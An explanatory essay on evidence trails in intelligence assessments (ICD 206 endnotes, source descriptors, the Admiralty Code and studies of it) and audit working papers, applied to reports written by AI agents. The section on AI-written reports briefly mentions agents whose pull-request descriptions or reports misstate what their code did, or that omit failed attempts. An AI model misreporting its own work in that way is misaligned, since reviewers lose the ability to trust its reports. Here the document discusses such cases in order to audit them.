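# Sourcing Standards in Intelligence Analysis and Auditors' Working Papers, and What They Offer AI-Written Technical Reports

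## Why does a report need a trail back to its evidence?

An evidence trail is the set of records that connects the claims in a report to the material behind them, such as documents, interviews, invoices, measurements and computer files. Intelligence agencies, accounting firms and government audit offices keep these records in different ways, but for much the same reason. The people who act on their reports cannot repeat the work. A minister reading an assessment of another country's missile programme cannot question the informant, and an investor cannot count the stock in a company's warehouse. An engineer with a test report on a bridge bearing may have the skill to run the tests again, but seldom has the time or the equipment.

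Readers in that position have to take a report on trust unless they, or a checker acting for them, can trace a given sentence to its evidence. A statement is one claim in a finished report that can be true or false and needs evidence. "The company held stock worth £4.1 million on 31 December" is a statement, but "The next chapter covers stock" is not. A long sentence may contain three or four statements. An evidence pointer is a recorded reference from a statement to the exact item that supports it. A reading list at the back of a report is not a set of evidence pointers, because it doesn't show which page supports which sentence, and anyone who doubts one figure has to read everything on the list.

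### Who writes, who reads and who checks

US intelligence analysts write assessments for officials elsewhere in government. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), sets out the sourcing rules. It is a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, and the Federation of American Scientists dates it to 22 January 2015. Analysts must add a numbered endnote, called a source reference citation, when they cite a source or their judgment depends on one. The stated aim is to let readers of the product judge the quality and scope of the sources and retrieve them if they wish. Agencies remove the sourcing before they publish an assessment for the general public. A companion directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires each agency to run a programme that evaluates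 its products. ODNI also conducts periodic reviews across all the agencies and reports the findings to Congress. Neither directive requires a second person to check every citation before a product goes out, though an agency may have its own rule.

In a financial audit, a company's managers prepare its accounts, an outside accounting firm examines them, and investors read the firm's short report on whether the accounts are fair. The trail is in the firm's working papers, which record the procedures the auditors performed, the evidence they obtained and the conclusions they reached. *AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, defines these papers as "the written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions". The newest text of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026. Within the papers, auditors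 connect figures using devices such as tick marks (symbols that show what check somebody did on a number) and lead schedules (lists of the accounts behind one line of the financial statements).

The working papers must also show who did each piece of work, who else reviewed it, and the date of the review. PCAOB requires them to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could understand from the papers alone what the team did and found. Actual readers include supervisors, the partner who reviews the quality of the engagement, inspectors from outside the firm, and the next firm to take on the client. PCAOB's examples of readers don't include ordinary shareholders, who benefit from the trail only through other people who follow it.

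The papers also matter long after the audit. If an auditor later suspects that the team skipped a procedure, the auditor must show with persuasive evidence that the team did it, and someone's recollection alone is not enough.

Government auditors have the most literal version of the practice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes its routine in a short article for the public. The team that drafts a report must link every sentence to its evidence, which GAO calls indexing. An analyst who took no part in the report then checks each link, weighs the evidence and accepts or rejects each sentence, which GAO calls referencing. GAO also reviews its own quality control every year, and every three years a group of international auditors examines the records to see how well staff did the indexing and referencing. This is the agency's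 own account, so it is good evidence of what the routine is meant to be but weaker evidence of how strictly people follow it. GAO also publishes *Government Auditing Standards*, the "Yellow Book", for auditors of federal, state and local programmes. The current edition (2024) applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

Intelligence analysis and auditing serve readers who cannot repeat the work in quite different ways. An intelligence official gets pointers to the evidence and can follow them if their clearance allows. Investors and members of Congress get a report that other people have checked against a file these readers will probably never see. They rely heavily on the checkers having done their job, which they can't easily tell from the finished report alone.

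### Four questions about one sentence

"The report is sourced" or "somebody checked it" can mean several things. Take an invented statement from an engineering report:

> The new seals cut leaks at the pumping station by 40 per cent.

Its evidence pointer reads "maintenance log, page 12". A checker can ask four questions about it.

1. Does the pointer lead somewhere?
2. Does the item match the statement?
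3. Is the item itself good evidence?
4. Was anything relevant left out?

The simplest check is whether the pointer leads somewhere. The log has to exist, the checker has to be able to open it, and it has to have a page 12. A pointer to "maintenance records" would partly fail, because the checker could find the records but not the right page. A broken pointer leaves the statement unsettled but doesn't make it false, since the seals may well have worked even if somebody has lost the log. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in its audit method for AI research systems, counting claims that the record contradicts separately from claims that the record cannot settle.

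Suppose page 12 exists and lists 20 leaks in March, before the station fitted the seals, and 12 in April. That is a 40 per cent drop, so the figure matches. But "cut" means that the seals caused the drop, and two monthly counts cannot establish that; the station may have run at lower pressure in April. A careful checker would accept "leaks fell by 40 per cent in the month after the station fitted new seals" and send the original back. The checker has to compare the whole wording with the source, and the number is often the easy part. ODNI's analytic standards similarly tell analysts to separate the information they received from the judgments they draw from it.

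Even after the author rewords the sentence to match page 12 exactly, it still matters who kept the log. The evidence is poor if a technician employed by the firm that sells the seals kept it, or if someone walked round the station once a week and wrote down whatever leaks were visible. ODNI's list of factors that affect a source's quality also applies to a pumping station's log: accuracy and completeness, possible deception, the age of the information, and the source's access, motivation, bias and expertise.

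Finally, page 13 might show 19 leaks in May, which the author read but left out by ending the account at April. Every pointer in the report leads to an item that matches, and the log is accurate, but the reader still gets a false idea of the seals. A checker who only follows the pointers will miss this, because none leads to page 13. To catch it, the checker must read around the cited page or know something about the work that is not in the report. The rules in both professions therefore put a duty on the people who produce the record. PCAOB requires auditors to keep information on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusions, and to record what they did about it. ODNI's standards require analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information in the product itself.

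The answers can differ because each question needs a different kind of work. A program can test in a second whether a file opens. Checking that the file matches the sentence takes a close reader, and judging the log takes someone who knows about pumps. GAO's referencer, who has to decide whether a sentence has enough credible evidence behind it, judges both the match and the quality of the evidence in a single verdict. This saves time, but a later reader who sees only the approval cannot tell how much attention went to each.

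### When an AI system writes the report

An AI-written technical report is one that an AI system drafts about code changes, experiments or evaluations, often its own. An evaluation tests how well a program or an AI model does on a set of tasks. Most of the systems that write these reports are agents, meaning language models that can use tools to edit files and run programs, then choose the next step based on the results.

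Some of these reports are a paragraph long, such as the written description in a pull request. A pull request is the usual way for a programmer or an agent to propose changes to a shared software project, and somebody then accepts or declines them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) calls these descriptions the primary channel by which human reviewers learn what an agent has changed. Reviewers can always read the code instead, but that takes longer, so pull requests include a description.

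Others are closer to scientific papers. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that starts from a research goal and a dataset, works for up to 12 hours and then writes three or four reports. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. The academic groups that tried it estimated that the findings of a full run would have taken them about six months to reach, though this is a rough figure based on seven answers that varied a good deal. Even if the true figure were a quarter of that, the reader would be in the same position as the minister and the investor. Each statement in a Kosmos report cites either a published paper or a notebook, which is a file containing analysis code and its output. The developers had scientists check a sample of statements, sorted by whether they came from the literature, a data analysis, or an interpretation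 that joins the two. Interpretations are the hardest to cite evidence for, because no single paper or notebook contains them.

What can the pointers in such a report lead to? *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has a list of five things, one of which should stand behind every factual statement in a machine-written paper: an identified publication, a specified dataset, a recorded experiment, an analysis that can be run, or a formally verified deduction. For reports on software and experiments, the everyday evidence is humbler:

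- Code changes. Software projects keep each saved version of the code under its own identifier, and a comparison of two versions shows line by line what somebody added or removed.
- Logs, the running notes that a program writes out as it works, including its error messages.
- Data files, both those that went into an experiment and those that came out.
- Settings, the values that somebody chose before the program started, such as how many examples to use.

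A run record is the stored settings, code version, logs and outputs of one computer experiment. Programmers commonly keep run records with a tracking tool such as MLflow, which stores each run's start and end times, the file that launched it, the input settings, the measured results with their full history, and any output files. According to its documentation, MLflow also stores the identifier of the code version, but only if the programmer launched the run as a packaged MLflow project. Programmers choose which settings to log, so a run record may lack one that mattered. MLflow can log automatically for some common programming libraries, which makes such omissions less likely.

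A single statement in such a report may need several pointers. Wang and colleagues distinguish three links that have to hold: from the earlier research to the idea, from the idea to the code that actually ran, and from the experiment to the conclusion. In their example, the second link breaks when the idea is to add something to an existing model, but the agent writes code that replaces the model. The resulting score is real, and a pointer to the run record would lead to it, but it belongs to a different comparison from the one in the report.

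A checker can often rerun technical evidence, which isn't possible with an informant's story. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish reading the code from running it in *Beyond the Text*. Reading the code shows whether it implements the method in the report, running it shows whether it produces the reported numbers, and neither check can replace the other. Their auditing system does both, but they say this leaves the quality of the evidence mostly untested, since a report and its code can agree completely even when the experiment is badly designed.

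The remaining difference is who makes the evidence. Auditors and intelligence analysts start with evidence that already exists, such as a company's invoices or an informant's account. An agent that reports on its own experiment may have written the code, picked the settings, produced the log and drafted the report, so Shen and colleagues assume in their problem definition that it was free to alter both the document and the code. In auditors' terms, the agent is the preparer of both the evidence and the conclusions. Finding out what it left out then depends on whether a record of the failed attempts survives. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes a record format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, that keeps failed experiments and abandoned approaches next to the claims, code and evidence. The format is meant for other AI agents as much as for people, on the grounds that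 an agent building on an earlier result needs to know how it was reached, just as a scientist does.

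## What must a US intelligence report say about its sources?

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. The US Senate's intelligence committee compared the estimate with the reporting behind it and concluded in July 2004 that the analysts had overstated most of the main judgments or lacked the evidence for them. The claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories, for example, came largely from a single informant, codenamed Curveball.

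Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, responding at least as much to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as to the failed estimate on Iraq. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) issued the first Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, on analytic standards, in June 2007 and the first ICD 206, on sourcing, on 17 October 2007. The current ICD 206 cites the 2004 act among its legal authorities but doesn't mention Iraq, so the estimate is linked to today's endnotes indirectly, through the act.

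ODNI revised both directives in January 2015. A July 2026 copy of FAS's index of directives lists no later version of ICD 206. The index could omit a small amendment, since it also gives only the 2015 date for ICD 203, which ODNI has since amended to require annual training for analysts, among other things. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an official list on a website that the office no longer updates, carries a notice that the policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The 2015 text therefore looks current, but the outcome of the review is unknown.

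### One standard among nine

ICD 203 sets five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine more detailed standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods. The first of the nine requires analysts to describe properly the quality and credibility of their sources, and ODNI refers them to ICD 206 for how to do it. The other eight cover expressing uncertainty, separating information from judgment, considering alternative explanations, relevance to the customer, logical argument, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy, and the use of charts and maps.

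The standard on uncertainty is the most closely connected to sourcing. ODNI gives analysts seven bands of probability with fixed words for each. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Besides how likely an event is, analysts separately state their confidence in the judgment, which depends on its basis, including how much source material they have and how good it is. An analyst may think a coup likely but have low confidence in that view because it rests on one old report. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers might confuse the two.

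### When a sentence needs a citation

ICD 206 covers only certain types of assessment. Each agency nominates types every year, and ODNI keeps a central list. The listed types are those that agencies base mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information.

Within those products, analysts should include a source reference citation when they mention a source directly ("according to...") or when their analysis depends on one. That analysis includes judgments, estimates, alternative hypotheses and confidence levels. An analyst who has low confidence because two reports disagree should cite both reports at that point. ODNI wants a citation *each time*, so a source that supports four judgments should be cited four times.

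The directive requires no citation for a plain fact that names no source and supports no judgment, whereas GAO's indexing requires a link for every sentence. The looser rule lets analysts focus on the sentences an official might act on, but a reader who finds a sentence without an endnote cannot tell whether the analyst thought it unimportant or forgot to cite it.

Under two further ODNI rules, a reader who opens a cited source should be able to see why it is relevant, and if not, the analyst must explain in the text. For example, a shipping record might contain only a container number, while a second report connects that number to a man who buys missile parts. A reader who looked up only the shipping record would not see its relevance, so the analyst has to explain how the two fit together.

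The other rule is that a citation should reference the "most original source" that presents the information in a form appropriate for analysis. Suppose an embassy reports a rumour and an assessment in May cites the embassy's report. Another assessment in July then cites the one from May. An analyst who cites both assessments appears to have two sources, but both rest on the same rumour. Citing the embassy's report directly makes this clear. It also saves the reader from following a chain in which each author may have changed the wording slightly. The qualification about form presumably lets an analyst cite a published report of an intercepted phone call, with a translation, instead of the recording.

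### What goes into the endnote

Analysts number the endnotes in sequence to match superscript numbers in the text. Each endnote has up to nine elements, some of which apply only to certain sources.

| Element | What it gives the reader |
|---|---|
| Marking of the endnote | How secret the endnote itself is |
| Originator, author, producer or owner | Who issued the material; for intelligence, this may be an agency, a named originator or the country of an allied service |
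| Unambiguous identifier | A serial number or similar tag that leads to one document |
| Title | The name of the document, which the analyst may omit if it would give away too much |
| Date | When the source came out, or when the analyst saw it online if the posting date is unknown |
| Page number | The place in the document, where it has pages |
| Classification of the extracted information | How secret the part that the analyst used is |
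| Classification of the whole source | How secret the rest of the document is |
| Source descriptor | What affects the source's quality; optional here if it is already in the text |

Five of these elements help a reader find the item, three deal with secrecy and one concerns quality. Only the page number leads the reader to a particular passage. For a long web page or a database without page numbers, an endnote can meet every requirement and still leave a checker searching at length for the evidence behind a sentence.

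People inside the agencies also use the endnotes. ODNI wants to measure how useful its sources are, and its *Source Citations* describes a standard citation format in XML, which labels each field so that software can read it. The people who collect intelligence can then count how often analysts use their material and manage their work accordingly. The format should also make it easier to trace collected information to the judgments it supports, and a program could use the fields to find missing elements or identifiers that no longer work.

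In 2015 ODNI also set out a plan to let readers open cited material directly, "without additional textual references", using digital certificates that prove their identity. It gave no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable".

### Describing one source, and then all of them

A source descriptor briefly explains what affects the quality or credibility of one source. Analysts include one when the source's quality matters to a judgment, or when the information is much older than the document that contains it. ODNI means the second condition to cover cases such as a June report of something a person saw in January, where the June date in the endnote would otherwise mislead readers.

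The best place for a descriptor is in the main text, where an official in a hurry will see it. If it isn't there, it must be in the endnote. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. This rule matters because the person who wrote the original report usually knows more about the informant than the analyst does, and an analyst who likes the information has a reason to make the informant sound better.

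For public sources, analysts may generally write their own descriptors. Babel Street, which sells open-source research software, gives a sample for an organisation's website: "Guest authors produce fact-based, original research but often from Y policy position." A reader learns from this that the facts may be sound but selected to favour a position. Some analysts also rate sources with letters and numbers, but a descriptor is always written in prose.

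A source summary statement covers the strengths, weaknesses and conflicts of all the sources taken together. It should identify which sources matter most to the key judgments, where sources confirm or contradict one another, and what specialist expertise the analysts used. Of the mechanisms, only this one lets a reader see at a glance that ten endnotes all lead back to two people. ODNI "strongly encourages" the statement but does not require it, and says it becomes more important as the product, the sources or the number of citations grows.

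### Enough sources, but not all of them

ODNI wants enough sourcing for readers to judge and retrieve the sources, "while avoiding exhaustive source listings". It doesn't specify how many endnotes to use, so a two-page note based on three reports may need three or four, and a long estimate may need a hundred.

The reason for restraint is partly practical. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ICD 208) repeats the advice and links it to faster decisions about whether others may reuse a product. Before an agency can share an assessment with, say, a state police force or an allied government, officials have to consider what it would reveal, and each extra secret source in the endnotes adds to that review.

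Long lists of sources don't help readers much either. If an analyst attaches 60 citations to a judgment that depends on two of them, the reader won't know which two to open, even if every citation leads to its source. ODNI therefore separates sources that support the analysis from those that only give background. Analysts may put background sources in optional appended reference citations, which come after the ordinary endnotes. These might list further reading or note that the analysts consulted academics outside government. Each one must briefly explain why it is there. Analysts may not use these citations only to show how widely they read, and they may not cite background reading in an ordinary endnote.

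Selective sourcing makes omissions harder to find, though. Analysts must acknowledge significant contrary information, which helps, but they judge what is significant. A good summary statement also helps, but it is voluntary.

### A worked example

Suppose that in June 2026 an analyst writes this about Astria, an invented country:

> Astria's navy has used the port of Karsa since 1974. We judge that the navy will likely base its new frigates there by the end of 2027.¹ According to a harbour pilot with direct access to the berths, who last saw them in March 2026, work on a longer pier has stopped.²

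The endnotes might read as follows, with U for unclassified and S for secret:

> Note 1. (U) Astrian Ministry of Defence; document 2026-114; (U) Naval Works Programme; 4 February 2026; page 31; information extracted: U; whole document: U. This official budget lists planned spending and does not record completed work.
>
> Note 2. (S) Name of the publishing agency; report 0612-26; (S) Port Construction at Karsa; 9 June 2026; page 2; information extracted: S; whole document: S.

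And the analyst adds a source summary statement:

> This assessment depends mainly on one public budget document, which shows that the navy has money for a frigate pier at Karsa. One human source contradicts it on the progress of the work. We have seen no satellite images of the port since January.

The first sentence has no citation because it names no source and the judgment about the frigates would be the same if the navy had arrived in 1980. If the analyst had argued that the navy would choose Karsa *because* it had been there for 50 years, the date would support a judgment and need an endnote.

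The second sentence is a judgment that depends on the budget, so it needs note 1. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. That figure isn't in the budget document, where page 31 lists a pier, a sum of money and perhaps the class of ship. The endnote identifies the evidence the analyst used, and the reader has to decide whether the reasoning is sound.

The third sentence needs note 2 because it cites the pilot directly. The source descriptor is in the text, as ODNI prefers when the text mentions a source, and covers both the pilot's access and the age of the information. Without the descriptor, a reader would assume from the report's June date that the pier was idle in June. The sentence also gives contrary information, which ICD 203 requires the analyst to acknowledge.

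If the analyst chose "likely" over "very likely" because of the pilot's report, the second sentence also depends on that report and arguably needs a citation to it under a strict reading of ICD 206. Only the analyst knows whether the report influenced that choice.

### Sources that vanish and reports that cannot wait

Readers can't check an endnote if its source no longer exists. Web pages change, and phone calls and briefings leave no record unless somebody writes one. The agency that wrote the product must keep a record of any such source, and of any source the agency doesn't store systematically, for at least one year. If the product's judgments have a stated period of validity, as in National Intelligence Estimates, the agency must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. It must also keep the full product, with all its sourcing, as the document of record.

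One year is a short time to require agencies to keep copies of web pages if the purpose is to find out what went wrong. The Senate committee finished its review of the Iraq estimate 21 months after the agencies issued it. Under the present minimum, an agency could by then have discarded its copy of a web page cited in an ordinary assessment, leaving a correct endnote but no source to check.

When an official needs an assessment before its endnotes can be finished, as in a crisis or a military operation, the agency may send it out without full sourcing. It must then reissue the assessment with the sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The reissued version helps later analysts and reviewers, but it may arrive after the official has acted.

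An agency can also apply in writing for an exemption from particular provisions, but only for a whole type of product, and only if it expects "mission critical circumstances" to consistently prevent compliance. The application must explain why the requirement is infeasible, and ODNI decides whether to grant it. An analyst who runs out of time on one paper cannot get an exemption but can use the 30-day rule.

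### What readers outside government get

Agencies often produce several versions of the same assessment. One common form is a tearline, a passage at the end of a document that officials can detach and share with people who have a lower clearance. Versions for a wider official readership should keep their sourcing where possible. If an endnote would reveal too much, the analyst can remove some details, provided that a reader with the right access can still find the source. A document number alone may be enough, because the standard identifiers that agencies assign to their documents are unclassified.

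The public gets no sourcing at all, because agencies remove the descriptors and the summary statement as well as the endnotes before publication. In the Karsa example, the public would lose the budget reference, the warning that the pilot's information was three months old, and the admission that nobody had seen a recent satellite image. They might be left with "the navy will likely base its new frigates there by the end of 2027". An outsider could find the budget, since it is public, but could not tell that the judgment depended on it.

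ODNI gives outside readers one protection. ICD 208 requires a version with the secrets removed to match the classified one in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and words of probability. The Iraq case shows the need for this rule, because the Senate committee found that the agencies' unclassified October 2002 paper on Iraq's weapons left out many of the caveats in the classified estimate. The public cannot compare the two versions and must rely on officials with access to do so, but it can record the judgments and see over time how many turn out right.

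### Material that an AI system produced

ICD 206 doesn't mention AI. ODNI addressed AI in a supplement, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), which covers public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence derived only from the first two. ODNI signed the supplement on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 standard it had never made public, as Federal News Network reported. An official database entry, *ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025), is dated 26 March 2025 because that is when the text was added. FAS lists only the December 2024 version.

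Concern about AI was already official policy. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a strategy from ODNI and the CIA called for new tradecraft and training to address the dangers of generative AI, including false information. Pangea Research, which publishes guides for intelligence practitioners and quotes the new standard at length, says the 2017 version didn't cover AI. The new one defines AI broadly enough to include software that recognises objects in satellite images as well as systems that write text.

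ODNI treats the AI tool as a source, and analysts must cite it in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. Ervin Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, lists the details to record:

- the name of the tool or system
- its measured performance, such as precision (the share of its positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of the real cases that it finds)
- where its training data came from
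- the model version and the relevant settings.

Pangea Research compares describing an AI system with describing a human source. Training data corresponds to the source's access, the accuracy rate to its reliability, and known failures and biases to its limitations. The comparison works well for a program that picks out aircraft in satellite images, because testers can run it on thousands of images and report that it is right 94 per cent of the time. It works less well for a system that writes text, because customers of a commercial language model seldom know exactly what its training data contained, and its score on a standard test is weak evidence that a particular paragraph about a port is accurate.

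For generative systems, the prompt is at least easy to record. Babel Street's sample descriptor names an invented platform and gives the full prompt, which requests a formal report on the city of Beijing and ends with the instruction "Include citations from National Geographic." But the descriptor doesn't show whether the platform supplied real citations, or whether the cited articles supported the text. Running the same prompt again may also produce a different report. Under the "most original source" rule in ICD 206, an analyst who wants to use a fact from that report should open the cited article and cite it directly. The analyst is then using the AI tool to find sources, which is much safer.

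Sometimes, however, the tool's output is itself the original source, as when a model estimates that a photograph shows a certain missile launcher with a score of 0.87. Chris Rasmussen, an adviser on open-source intelligence at ODNI, told GovCIO Media & Research for *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts who use a machine's answers, inferences, judgments or scores can now cite them and then cite how the machine determined them, "with the right specs underneath them". The details in Zubic's list matter most for a score like this, since the reader has no underlying article to check.

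Commercial data raises a similar problem because companies collect social media posts, press reports and economic figures from elsewhere, add things such as locations or estimates of mood, and sell the result. If the provider isn't the original source, the citation should state who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and any changes or additions. Analysts should also give the most stable location available. Pangea Research gives the example of a background check service that draws on court records and credit agencies. If an analyst cited only the service, a reader couldn't tell how current or complete the records were.

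How much sourcing detail an analyst must give depends on the product. A full open-source assessment needs citations with descriptors, while a daily media summary need only identify where each item came from. Internal databases need good labelling but no formal citations.

In all these cases an analyst uses an AI tool's output in their own work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, also distributes intelligence that AI itself generates. In 2025, according to ExecutiveGov, the agency's director described a standard disclosure on these products that tells customers which type of AI the agency used. The software produces the disclosure automatically. Because it applies to the whole product, a commander who doubts one sentence still needs an evidence pointer to the image that sentence came from.

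## Do source reliability ratings tell the reader how far to trust a source?

Under ICD 206, American analysts describe their sources in prose. The Admiralty Code, which is older, is a letter and a number that an intelligence officer attaches to a raw report, such as an informant's account or an intercepted message, before passing it on. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, developed it during the Second World War. The US Army and NATO adopted it, and NATO's 2016 doctrine still contains it.

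The letter rates the source, and the number rates the particular piece of information. The definitions below follow Icard's *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024).

| Letter | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; has always been reliable |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; information has been valid most of the time |
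| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has given valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has given valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; has a record of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a rating |

| Number | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Other independent sources confirm it |
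| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed but possible; there is no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a rating |

Suppose a customs officer who has never been wrong reports that a certain ship is carrying missile parts. The ship's route fits the report, but nobody else has mentioned the cargo. The report is rated A3, with A for the best kind of source and 3 for information that is possibly true. F and 6 come last on their scales but aren't the worst ratings. A new informant gets an F because he has no record yet, and may turn out to be excellent.

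The officer who assigns the code and the analyst who reads it are often different people. The officer may have known the informant for years, and the analyst may be in another country. The officer can choose a poor code, or the analyst can misinterpret a good one.

### Why the letter and the number should be independent

NATO tells officers to judge the source and the information separately, because a trusted informant sometimes passes on gossip and a known liar sometimes hands over a genuine document. If an officer marks the liar's document as a 5 because of his record, the analyst sees E5, counts that record twice, and never learns that two other sources support the document. Separate ratings also let her pick out the odd cases, which may be the ones most worth her time. An A5, for example, means that a trusted source contradicts everything else on file, so either the source or the file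 is wrong.

Rating a source separately from its report is harder than it sounds. If nothing else is known about a subject, the source's record is the best guide to whether the report is true, as Samet (1975) pointed out in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. But when an A source reports on such a subject, the definitions require the officer to call the report "doubtfully true" (4) or say that its truth cannot be judged (6), and the officer probably thinks neither.

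The top rating on the number scale has a different problem. A rating of 1 means that other sources have confirmed a report, which usually makes it more probable, but Samet asked what happens when a few sources confirm each other on something very unlikely. The word "independent" in the definition is meant to deal with this, but it works only if the officer can tell that the sources are independent.

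### How officers assign the codes

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) collected ratings that US intelligence staff gave to reports during Army field exercises. By Icard's account, 608 of the 695 joint ratings (87 per cent) paired a letter and number of matching rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 518 were B2. Officers never used 21 of the 36 possible codes. When the letter and number differed in rank, the letter was higher in 75 cases and the number in 12.

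Officers who had judged the letter and the number separately would probably have produced more codes like A3 and C1. The clustering doesn't prove that the officers were careless, because reliable sources do tend to be right and most of the reports in the exercise may have been fairly good. But at least in that exercise, the number added very little to the letter, since a reader who saw a B could have guessed the 2.

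A follow-up by Baker and Mace is stronger evidence against the ratings because it compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with those their instructors had already settled for the same reports. According to Samet, the officers differed from the instructors about 15 per cent of the time on the source and 49 per cent of the time on the information. A flow chart of simple questions, designed to lead officers to the right code, did not help. Even if the instructors were sometimes wrong, disagreement on about half the information ratings shows that the two trained groups were not using the scale in the same way.

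### How readers interpret them

Samet tested how readers interpret the ratings. He gave 37 US Army captains, who were close to finishing a career course in military intelligence, the same written tasks twice, two weeks apart. He excluded another 12 officers because some of their responses were incoherent, so the results probably overstate how well the average reader interprets the ratings.

In one task, each captain saw 100 pairs of codes, such as A3 and C1. One code in each pair was for a report predicting an attack on camp X and the other for a report predicting an attack on camp Y, and the captain chose the more likely attack. In each pair, one report had the better letter and the other the better number. The captains chose the attack whose report had the better number 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

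In another task they estimated the probability of an attack reported under each of 25 codes, leaving out F and 6. Their estimates averaged 96 per cent for A1 and 14 per cent for E5. For the mixed codes, they averaged 75 per cent for E1 and 38 per cent for A5. One step down the number scale lowered the estimate by about 15 points and one step down the letter scale by about 7, so the number had roughly twice as much effect.

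The captains' answers varied widely around these averages. When asked what probability "fairly reliable" meant on its own, they gave answers from 40 to 80 per cent, and the range for "possibly true" was the same. An officer may therefore write C to mean 45 per cent, and a reader may take it to mean 75. The captains agreed much better on the order of the codes. Samet compared every captain's ranking of the 25 codes with every other captain's, and the average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So they could usually agree on which of two reports was stronger, but not on how strong either one was.

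Twenty-four of the 37 said they could not truly judge the source and the information independently, which matched their behaviour. When Samet gave them one half of a code and asked how likely each value of the other half was, only ten answered as if the two halves were unrelated. Even so, more than 80 per cent blamed problems with the scales on the officers who use them rather than on the scales themselves.

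Samet found each captain's numerical readings fairly consistent from one session to the next. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, describe a comparison between the two tasks. A captain who chose the A3 attack over the C1 attack should also have given A3 the higher probability. They report that in a third of cases the answers were ambiguous (the captain gave both codes the same probability) or inconsistent (he gave the rejected code the higher one), and that the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. Answering the same question in two forms is a harder test than repeating a task two weeks later, and it is closer to intelligence work.

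Codes whose letter and number conflict, such as A5, seem likely to be harder to interpret than codes whose halves agree, such as A1 or E5. Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested this in two small experiments with 57 intelligence analysts, asking them twice how likely information with a given code was to be accurate. The analysts' two answers were more consistent for codes whose halves agreed.

Kelly and colleagues, who include Mandel, tried to confirm the result with more people but could not replicate it. They recruited 74 analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and then 175 members of the public from an online panel in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six codes with no report attached. Everyone saw A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely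 they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one on trustworthiness.

Analysts answered most consistently for in-between codes, such as A3, and least consistently for A1 and E5, which the 2023 study had found easiest. Members of the public also answered most consistently for in-between codes, but the difference was clear only against A5 and E1.

Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured a change of mind. The 2023 scoring rule tended to treat a change from 50 to 45 as a larger error than a change from 95 to 90. People give extreme answers to A1 and E5, so those codes looked steady partly because of the rule. Kelly and colleagues used a rule that mildly penalises extreme answers, and when they rescored the 2023 data with it, the in-between codes came out best there too. But their rule could also make A1 and E5 look worse than they are. The fairest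 test compares codes that all draw answers near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, C3 had a smaller average error (0.16) than A5 (0.21) or E1 (0.24), which fits the original idea, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

Their comparison of A5 with E1 bears more directly on trust. Asked how *accurate* the information was likely to be, the analysts rated E1 higher, though the difference was small and did not appear for A3 against C1 or for C5 against E3. Asked how *trustworthy* the information was, they rated the code with the better letter higher in all three pairs. The public showed no preference on accuracy but rated the code with the better letter as more trustworthy in two of the three pairs. Both questions were about the information, not the source, yet the word "trustworthy" was enough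 to make people consider the letter. The same analyst can therefore rank A5 and E1 in opposite orders, depending on which question she is asked.

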